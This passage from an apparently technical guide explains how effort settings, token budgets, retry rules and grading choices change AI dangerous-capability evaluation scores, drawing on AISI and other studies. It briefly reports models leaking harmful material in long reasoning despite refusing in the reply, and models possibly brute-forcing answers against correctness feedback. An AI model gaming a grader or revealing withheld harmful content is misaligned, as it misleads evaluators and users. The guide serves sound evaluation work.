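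The leading model changed with the number of tokens on all three tests. On school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. GPT-OSS had taken the lead by 512 tokens and reached 94.9% at 4,096. Both leads were too large to be chance, except around the crossover. On science, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led at 512 tokens, the 70B model led at 1,024, and GPT-OSS and the 70B model were nearly tied at 4,096. The evidence for a reversal on competition mathematics is weaker, since GPT-OSS's final lead of 70.8% to 67.1% wasn't statistically significant.

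Truncation explains much of this. Qwen writes long reasoning, and even a 4,096-token cap cut off 59.7% of its answers on the science test, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. On competition mathematics with the same cap, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen led on the problems that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson argue that both rankings are legitimate, because the first measures whether a model can answer within the cap and the second measures whether it can answer given enough tokens. The second is usually more relevant to a safety test, because an attacker who sees a truncated answer will raise the cap. But the problems that all four models finished are generally the easier ones, so it's better to rerun everything with a higher cap than to discard the unfinished answers.

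They also report that models answered 3.6 to 25.8% of questions correctly at one cap and incorrectly at a higher one, depending on the model and test. Counting only finished answers reduced the rate, but it still reached 19.1% for Llama 3 8B on science. They call this genuine overthinking, and at least 86% of the questions where it occurred affected only one of the four models.

That interpretation is doubtful. The caps only cut off the output, and the models ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model produce the same text every time. A model that finishes its answer in 500 tokens should therefore write the same answer under a cap of 4,096, unless the prompt mentioned the limit. Small variations between runs are a more likely cause. They would also explain why different models went from right to wrong on different questions, and why the rate was highest for the smallest model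 on the hardest test, where it was probably guessing a lot. Evaluators who see a score drop at a higher setting should repeat both runs before attributing the drop to overthinking.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) provides better evidence that reasoning can hurt performance. It presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer: simple counting questions padded with irrelevant facts, predictions from data that includes a misleading variable, and logic puzzles with many constraints. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the irrelevant facts distracted them. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better but tended to mistake a question for a familiar problem that resembled it. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the results show that the effect exists, but not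 how common it is. Still, a cyber task can create a similar distraction by filling a model's context with thousands of lines of irrelevant output.

Zeng and colleagues describe a trace in which the model wrote "Wait" early on and found that it had misread the problem. More than a thousand tokens later, it wrote "Wait" again and used another 700 tokens questioning a step it had already confirmed. Budget forcing adds "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning, so it may lead the model to recheck confirmed steps more often than it helps the model find mistakes.

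A model can also fall into a loop. One small model, fine-tuned on shortened reasoning, repeated the same wrong subtraction 286 times until it reached its cap of 8,192 tokens. In the log, this run would look like any other censored failure because it ended at the limit, but a larger cap would only have produced more repetitions.

To test for overthinking, the evaluator has to compare different settings on the same problems. Comparing long and short answers at the same setting is misleading, because harder problems both take longer and fail more often. Zeng and colleagues found that correct answers were much shorter than wrong ones, but this would happen even if every extra token helped.

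In Zeng and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fall as reasoning effort rises. Its average on the four mathematics sets was 65.0% at low, 63.0% at high, 60.0% at xhigh and 56.8% at max. On AIME, it solved 24 of 30 problems at low and 13 at max. Taking these results at face value as strong inverse scaling would be a mistake.

The study's standard prompt for closed models told them to think for at most 2,048 tokens, and a model is most likely to run out of tokens at max effort. The same model also scored between 16% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option test. Guessing would give 25%, and the much older GPT-4o scored 86.8%. The set-up or grading was probably at fault.

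Longer reasoning can also reveal material that the reply withholds. In the robustness study that describes budget forcing, Wu and colleagues gave open models harmful requests with budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. The refusal rate hardly changed, staying around 70% for Qwen3-8B. When they graded the reasoning instead of the reply, the share of safe responses fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew. Part of the reason is that longer reasoning has more chances to reveal harmful material. If each token had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so, 100 tokens would reveal some 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. Evaluators of open-weight models should grade the reasoning as well as the reply, since users can read both.

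### Running a pilot

An evaluator can find a good setting by running a *pilot*, a small set of tasks tried at every setting before the main evaluation. In this invented example, the pilot has 20 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard tasks, each answered in a single call. The model attempts every task five times at each setting, with a cap of 16,000 output tokens:

| Setting | Average reasoning tokens | Calls that hit the cap | Easy | Medium | Hard |
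|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 700 | 0% | 95% | 48% | 5% |
| Medium | 2,400 | 0% | 96% | 66% | 14% |
| High | 6,000 | 1% | 93% | 69% | 27% |
| Max | 9,500 | 24% | 84% | 60% | 22% |

High has the best average, but nearly a quarter of the calls at max hit the token cap, so max's lower average may reflect the cap rather than overthinking. When the evaluator raises the cap to 64,000 tokens and reruns max, the model scores 94% on the easy tasks, 72% on the medium ones and 44% on the hard ones.

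The best setting now depends on difficulty. On easy tasks all four settings do equally well, so low is best because it uses the least compute. On medium tasks, settings above medium add little. On hard tasks max scores clearly higher than the rest, and an evaluator who chose high from the first table would have reported 27% instead of 44%. Differences of two or three points are too small to interpret here, because each score comes from 100 attempts and has a standard error of up to five points, or more if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

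Picking the setting with the highest score also biases that score upward. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of five points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. The evaluator should use the pilot to choose the setting and report the score from fresh runs.

Task ratings can't replace the pilot. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how hard a problem is in computing theory and how many tokens models spent on it. One model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting a list of 80 numbers than on finding numbers in the list that add up to a target, even though the second problem is much harder in theory. Sorting requires a long, exact output, and any error makes the answer wrong.

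Evaluators can't rely on the names of the settings either. Inspect caps "high" at 16,000 reasoning tokens, while *ReasonLab* caps it at 24,576. Even under the same 8,192-token cap, Gemini 2.5 Pro used nearly three times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.4. To compare models from two developers, the evaluator should plot each model's score against the tokens it used and check the log to see why each call ended.

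A setting that works in one domain may not work in another. Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a program to predict which of their four models would answer a question correctly. Telling the program the token cap improved its choices when they trained and tested it on the same subject. When they trained it on mathematics and tested it on science, the relationship between tokens and accuracy did not hold, and telling it the cap lowered accuracy from 24.2% to 22.9%.

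Nearly all the evidence on effort comes from exam questions, which differ considerably from dangerous-capability tasks. In a cyber task, effort also affects tool calls and how quickly the token budget runs out. The evaluator therefore needs a separate pilot for each domain, using the same tools and scaffold as the main evaluation, because the best setting for virology questions may not be best for breaking into a network.

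## Setting the token budget and the rules for retries

After choosing an effort setting, the evaluator must decide how many tokens each run may use in total and whether the model can retry after a wrong answer. Published results often omit both. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, that report scores on the seven benchmarks they studied. Of these, 42 didn't report a token limit, 28 didn't report how many answers a model could submit in one run, and 34 didn't report the number of runs per task.

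Their own study, which came out of AISI in June 2026, measured how much these choices change a score.

### What the AISI study did

The main experiment tested three generations of Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on the first five benchmarks below. The data for the two cyber benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests of ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and five on the network attack.

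| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Medical answers, marked with doctors' rubrics | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
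| AISI capture-the-flag | Self-contained hacking problems | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One 32-step network attack | 1 | 100 million |

Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. In the "no feedback" condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the "oracle feedback" condition, it was told whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cyber tests used only the oracle feedback condition.

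McFadyen and colleagues kept the effort setting the same throughout, allowing up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Since they tested only one setting, the study can't show whether a model should use extra tokens for longer thinking at each step or for more steps.

Raising the token cap has no effect if something else ends the run first. The most common obstacle is the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. If a conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per call and the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time, it fills a 200,000-token window after 100 calls, by which point the run has used about 10 million tokens. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million would change nothing, and the evaluator might conclude that the model had reached the limit of its capability.

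*Context compaction* avoids this. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software had the model write a summary and replaced the earlier turns with it. If a summary brings the context down to 30,000 tokens, the average call resends about 80,000, so each further 10 million tokens allows about 125 calls. A summary can also lose something the model needs later, such as a password it found fifty calls earlier, so evaluators should read a few summaries.

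The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each unsuccessful answer, a prompt invited it to refine that answer or try a substantially different approach. To stop models from submitting the same answer forever, a *repetition guard* watched for three or more submissions in a row with no tool use between them. If a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them all equivalent, the run ended. (On FrontierMath, the guard also compared submissions that had calculations between them.)

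### Drawing the capability curve

To draw a capability curve, the evaluator needs to know when each run succeeded. Let $s_i$ be the final score of run $i$, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The run's curve is

$$S_i(t) = s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

which is zero until the run succeeds and $s_i$ from then on. The capability curve is the average over all runs. If five runs have a cap of 10 million tokens, and three of them succeed after 0.4, 3 and 8 million, the curve stands at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

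One set of long runs gives the whole curve of score against token budget, so evaluators don't need to repeat the test at every budget. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, which may be false if the scaffold tells it how many tokens remain. Because each run keeps its best score, the curve also can't fall when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

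The rule for counting tokens affects the curve's position more than its shape. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study that gave agents 100 million tokens per task, counts cached input in full. It argues that on a logarithmic axis, leaving cached input out would only move the curve sideways, since the context window limits how much text each call can resend. That holds for long runs, but the size of the shift can differ between two models, so comparing them requires the same counting rule for both.

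To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

Suppose a model scores 40.0% at 5 million tokens and 40.6% at its cap of 10 million. The slope is 0.6/log₁₀(2), or about 2 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The study treats a slope below 1 point as "weak remaining growth", so this curve counts as still rising.

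The cut-off corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points in the last doubling, so one or two late successes can push a slope past it. On FrontierMath, where each model had only 60 runs per condition, a single late success adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with 355 runs per model, one late success gives a slope of 0.94 and two give 1.9. An evaluator who reports a slope should therefore also report how many successes it is based on.

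### How much the usual budgets miss

The study compared each score at its token cap with the score at a typical published budget. For benchmarks that limit time or turns instead of tokens, it estimated how many tokens its own runs had used by the time they reached that limit. Where published budgets varied, it used the largest.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
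|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but they are probably standard deviations across the six models. If so, some models gained over 20 points on FrontierMath and others gained almost nothing. That would fit the curves, in which the two oldest models flattened early and the newer ones generally kept improving. The FrontierMath average is very uncertain because it covers only twelve problems, which may also have been in the newer models' training data.

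The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as having little headroom, but the study raised TerminalBench's budget by only 37%. By this measure, its curve was nearly as steep as the one for FrontierMath, and all six models were still above the slope cut-off at 10 million tokens. We can't tell from these data how far the gains would have continued.

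In a July post about the same research, AISI gave figures that seem to conflict with these, reporting that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The figures differ mostly because the paper includes only gains above 7.3 and 16 million tokens.

The post's percentages also seem to be relative increases. It gives about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens, which can't be an average gain in points if the models gained only 11.9 points from 64,000 tokens upwards. A TerminalBench score of 53% at 1 million tokens, 64.7% at 7.3 million and 66% at 10 million would fit both accounts. (The paper's baseline for Humanity's Last Exam is itself unclear. It describes the 64,000 tokens as output in one place and as the total in another.)

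The evidence for large budgets is strongest for cyber tasks. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In its cyber-range study, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

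This is consistent with MIRI's view that inference has diminishing returns, because if every doubling adds the same number of points, each extra token adds less than the one before. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. AISI and MIRI differ on whether performance eventually stops rising, and the answer seems to depend on the task. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one, while the three models between them kept improving.

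### Flat curves that come from the rules

Every model's HealthBench curve flattened within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This is plausible, but the experiment tests it poorly because hardly any HealthBench run came near its 10-million-token cap.

When models received no feedback, the repetition guard ended 100% of runs on HealthBench, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath, 92% on SWE-Bench Pro and 66% on TerminalBench, where the other 34% ran out of tokens. The HealthBench result therefore shows that models soon stopped offering new answers under this prompt, but it doesn't show what they could do if they had to work on an answer for 10 million tokens.

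McFadyen and colleagues describe weak scaling as a property of their protocol. They used one simple scaffold and warn that a different one might give larger gains. They also note that the guard may be stricter on some benchmarks than others, because it relies on a model's judgement of what counts as the same answer.

### What newer models do with more tokens

An average score can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it more often solves tasks it could already solve. The study separates three quantities. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. *Reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

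Suppose an old model solves task A in two runs out of five, using 200,000 output tokens, and never solves task B. A new model solves A in all five runs, using 100,000 tokens, and solves B in two. The new model is more reliable on A, uses fewer tokens on it, and can solve a task the old model couldn't, but a test with a small token budget might show only the improvement on A.

Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks with enough tasks to analyse, and the gains on capture-the-flag, FrontierMath and TerminalBench were concentrated on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models attempt harder tasks, which could hide gains in efficiency, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated that analysis using only tasks every model could solve. The result was much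 the same, although FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few to analyse.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens on only some benchmarks. The study measured how steeply each model's curve rose once the model had begun to solve tasks, then correlated that steepness with release date. The correlation was 0.94 for capture-the-flag, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 for the other three benchmarks.

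Progress also varies by task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator who saves money by testing a new model only on tasks the old one failed would miss those declines and overestimate the improvement.

The same token cap can restrict one model much more than another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of agents that lay out analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A cap of 15 million would probably have cut off many of GLM-5.3's runs and few of Astra's. Token use is also not a reliable guide to capability, since the weaker model here used about three times as many tokens.

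### Retries and correctness feedback

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on every benchmark. The table shows the gain from the first submission to the best result, in percentage points, and the number of submissions it took to get 90% of that gain:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions without feedback | Submissions with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
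| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |

Telling the model whether its answer was right clearly improved its eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The other differences weren't statistically significant. Where feedback helped, the successful runs used slightly more submissions, so the feedback seems to have kept models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

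On Humanity's Last Exam, some of the gain could come from eliminating wrong answers. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but if the answer is a small whole number, a model can still try 1, 2, 3 and so on until the grader accepts one. The long series of short attempts on this benchmark is consistent with this kind of guessing, and an evaluator could check by reading the submissions.

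Telling the model whether its answer is correct is fair when a real user would know too. A hacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works, so this feedback is fair in most cyber tests. In biology, checking an answer can take weeks of laboratory work, so telling the model that it is wrong after every incorrect answer gives it help that a real user couldn't provide.

### Which submission should count

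The study counts a run as successful if at least one of its submissions is correct. With oracle feedback this makes no difference, because the run stops at the first correct answer. Without feedback, the model can submit a wrong answer, then the right one, then another wrong one, and the run still passes. The score therefore measures whether the right answer was among the submissions, even if the model couldn't tell which one it was.

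McFadyen and colleagues tested this by scoring the no-feedback runs on their first or last submission instead. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The paper states that rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to reach a correct solution and keep it. That can be true only of the last submission, since the first scored 12.7 points below the best.

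The any-correct rule suits a user who can easily test each answer, while the last-submission rule suits a user who has to act on the model's final answer. A user might also ask another model to choose among the answers. In a small pilot, this recovered much of the difference between the two scores on some benchmarks. An evaluator who records every submission can report all of these scores from the same runs.

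Crediting the best of many submissions also magnifies grading errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers checked the model grader against two stronger models that almost always agreed. The grader had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers (about 0.05%). If errors are independent, a run with $N$ wrong submissions passes by mistake with probability $1-(1-0.0005)^N$. That is 0.5% for ten submissions but 39% for the limit of 999. Few runs can have come near the limit, so the effect in this study was small.

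The same grader had rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, so in the feedback condition it sometimes told models to try again after they had answered correctly.

HealthBench has a more serious problem, because the differences between its grader's scores and the stronger models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Errors in both directions cancel in an average, but the study takes the highest score in each run, so the paper's argument that they cancel doesn't apply. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.20 too high. Some errors repeat for the same question, which reduces the effect, but a substantial part of HealthBench's apparent gain from retries could still be grading noise.

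### One long run or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one long run or ten runs of 1 million each. If a task takes 3 million tokens to complete, all ten short runs will fail and the long one may succeed. If each short run has a 30% chance of finding the right idea, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will find it, while in a single long run the model may stick with a bad idea throughout.

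To compare the two, the study estimated pass@1 for one run with the whole budget and pass@10 for ten runs with a tenth of it each:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
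| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Ten short runs did much better than one long run on the two question-answering benchmarks, though grading noise affects the HealthBench result here too. The other three require the model to build on its own work over many steps, and splitting the budget there helped only near the cap. The newest models gained least from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

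*Interaction Scaling* (2026) found a similar reversal at far smaller budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, the best of several independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks, compared with 58% for a single agent that revised its work after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, the revising agent solved 93% and the independent attempts 78%. Each task is worth almost 7 points, but the gap at 5,000 tokens is equivalent to more than two tasks.

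For a dangerous-capability test on long tasks, the evaluator should make each run long enough before adding more runs. The evaluator still needs several runs, because one can't show reliability.

### Runs of a billion tokens

Some tasks need far more than 50 million tokens. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has a model rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original program, read its documentation and test its own version against some examples. The model passes only if its version reproduces the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden ones.

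Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for \$251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks cap spending at \$1 to \$10 per task, which would have ended this run long before it finished. The attempt still failed under the strict requirement to pass every test, because the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001. The models may also have seen the original code in training, although memorisation didn't seem to explain most of the successes.

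Even these budgets haven't been large enough to find the limit on the hardest tasks. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost \$2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that no model had solved any of the largest programs, but that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

The original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per run, except on the largest programs, and had no time limit. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days, according to Epoch AI. At 100,000 tokens per call, a model would have to make a call every six seconds for the whole week to use the full budget, so runs will often reach the time limit first. The 19-day run would exceed it. An evaluator who raises the token cap has to check the time limit too.

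### The bill

The five main benchmarks in the AISI study contain 398 tasks. With six models, two feedback conditions and five runs each, that makes

$$398 \times 6 \times 2 \times 5 = 23{,}880$$

trajectories. If every one had used its full cap, the total would have been about 329 billion tokens. At \$2.68 per million, the rate in the earlier example with a caching discount, that comes to roughly \$880,000. The real figure must be much lower, because most runs ended early.

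Testing one model for one purpose costs far less. AISI reports that cyber runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about \$10 on average, and that the most expensive cost less than \$60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about \$3,550. Irregular ran its own cyber tasks with a limit of 1,000 turns, and the average cost per run ranged from under \$1 for easy tasks to nearly \$100 for a few of the hardest.

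### Choosing a cap and recognising a plateau

One way to choose a cap uses *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular proposed this measure for estimating whether a cyber task is economically feasible, and AISI calculates it at several caps to find where it is lowest. Take ten attempts at one task, at \$1 per million tokens. Three succeed after 6, 7 and 8 million tokens, one succeeds after 40 million, and six never do:

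| Cap (million tokens) | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | \$50 | 0 | – |
| 8 | \$77 | 3 | \$26 |
| 20 | \$161 | 3 | \$54 |
| 40 | \$301 | 4 | \$75 |
| 50 | \$361 | 4 | \$90 |

The cheapest cap is 8 million tokens. AISI suggests that finding this low point can give a good estimate of capability without overspending. It works well for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a poor way to set the cap for a claim that a model is below a threshold, because it would miss the fourth success in this example, and on a harder task the late success might be the only one.

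To support a claim that a model is below a capability threshold, the evaluator should base the token budget on what the covered actors could spend and on the length of the tasks, since longer tasks need more tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low cap is still reasonable for tracking progress over time. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its trend estimates because, without it, the models solve too much of the suite for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

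A pilot on the hardest tasks then shows whether the starting cap is high enough. Suppose the evaluator makes five runs on each of 20 tasks with a cap of 10 million tokens, and records when each successful run succeeded and why each failed run ended. Thirty runs succeed, 25 run out of tokens and the repetition guard ends 45. The score is 30%, but a higher cap could raise it to as much as 55%, because the 25 censored runs (those that ran out of tokens) might have succeeded.

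Only those 25 runs need a larger budget. If the scaffold can save and resume them, the evaluator can continue them to 50 million tokens. Suppose ten more succeed, which raises the score to 40%, and the evaluator then continues the last 15 to 100 million tokens, but none succeeds. The score is flat over a full doubling of the budget, but this result comes from only 15 runs. If each had an 18% chance of succeeding in that stretch, all 15 would still fail about one time in twenty. Reading the end of each log helps to show whether the score has plateaued, because a model that has repeated one failed command for 20 million tokens is better evidence of a plateau than a model that was still breaking into new machines.

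The 45 runs that the guard ended can't be used to judge the effect of larger budgets. The evaluator should rerun some of them with the guard off, or with a prompt that asks for a new approach, and should do the same for any run ended by a time limit, a submission limit or a full context window. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks of the right difficulty for another model, shows how much a time limit can lower a score. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes, mainly because the extra time let it try its drafts on the other model and adjust them.

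The average score can also look flat while the model is still reaching new tasks. One newly solved task out of 71, with two successes in five runs, adds only 0.6 points. AISI is therefore working on "minimum informative budgets", defined by whether a model's *reach* has stopped rising. An evaluator can apply the same test by listing the tasks the model first solved in the last doubling of the budget. If there are any and the evaluator can't afford a larger budget, the result is a lower bound, and the report should give the slope at the cap beside the score.

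## Estimating capability from difficulty and compute together

After the runs, the evaluator knows how long each task takes a skilled human, how many tokens the model used in each run, and whether it succeeded. To estimate a time horizon, the evaluator fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. An average success rate ignores task length and token use. It also depends on the mix of tasks, since a suite with more easy tasks gives every model a higher score.

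### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve for this. With logarithms to base 2, the probability that a model completes a task is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $\beta$. The fitting software searches for the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

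Take a model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and $\ln 4$ is about 1.39. The task therefore has to be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon:

$$h_{80} = \frac{120}{2^{2.31}} \approx 24 \text{ minutes}.$$

This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The same curve gives a 95% horizon of four minutes, but they don't think their data can support estimates at such high success rates, because a few faulty tasks would determine the result.

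The curve also predicts that this model completes 23% of eight-hour tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore still be able to do a dangerous task that takes a person a full day.

The formula closely resembles the one from item response theory, with $\log h$ in place of the model's ability and $\log t$ in place of the task's difficulty. But METR gives each model its own slope, while the two-parameter version of item response theory gives one to each task.

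Measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people, instead of inferring it from the models' results, gives the horizon a unit that people understand. But a ten-minute task stays rated at ten minutes even if every model fails it. If each model has its own slope, the ranking can also depend on the chosen success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 38 minutes. It ranks below the model in the example at 50% and above it at 80%, so evaluators should pick the success rate before they see the results.

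The logistic model assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimated each task's difficulty for AI with item response theory, then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a type of flexible curve. Over most of the range, each doubling of human time added about the same amount of difficulty, but between 2 and 30 minutes it added very little. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The spline version also predicted held-out results better.

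### How the token budget changes the horizon

In this invented example, a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths, once with a small token budget and once with a large one:

| Budget | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours | Length at which half succeed | 50% horizon from the logistic fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Large | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 14 hours |

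The horizon read directly from the groups rises from 2 hours to 16. The fitted values are slightly lower because the logistic curve has to pass near all three points. Either way, the larger budget makes the same model's horizon eight or nine times longer.

Some of the 16 failures at the small budget must have been censored, since the model later solved nine of those tasks. An evaluator can count censored runs as failures if the report labels the result "the horizon at this budget". Dropping them is worse because it can remove all the data on long tasks. If all ten of the 16-hour runs hit the cap, for example, the horizon would depend entirely on shorter tasks.

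Survival analysis, which can account for people who give up on a task, also works for models that run out of tokens. Let $F(b)$ be the probability that a run succeeds within $b$ tokens, and let $f$ be its density. A run that succeeds after $\kappa$ tokens contributes $f(\kappa)$ to the likelihood, and a run stopped at the cap $B$ contributes $1-F(B)$, the probability that it hadn't succeeded by then. $F$ must be allowed to level off below 1, because some runs would never succeed. This method correctly accounts for the runs stopped at the cap, but there are no data beyond $B$, so any estimate for larger budgets depends on the shape the evaluator assumes for $F$.

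More tokens won't help with every failure. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1 and judged that the model had abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of them, which still had budget left.

In July 2026, AISI published time horizons at several token budgets for its suite of narrow cyber tasks. It fitted a logistic curve to "token-censored" success rates, which presumably means that a run counts as a success only if the model solved the task within the given budget. For one recent frontier model, the 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. At the current frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

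The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. It depends on the fitted slope and on the penalty AISI used to keep the fit stable. It is good evidence that the 2-hour figure was far too low for an attacker with a larger budget, but weak evidence that the true value is 14 hours rather than 10 or 30.

The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons, measured at 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month figure also held for the past year, the steeper trend would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months. Part of the difference may come from extrapolating beyond the suite, which affects the newest models most. But newer models generally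 gain more from extra tokens, so a larger budget should steepen the trend somewhat.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

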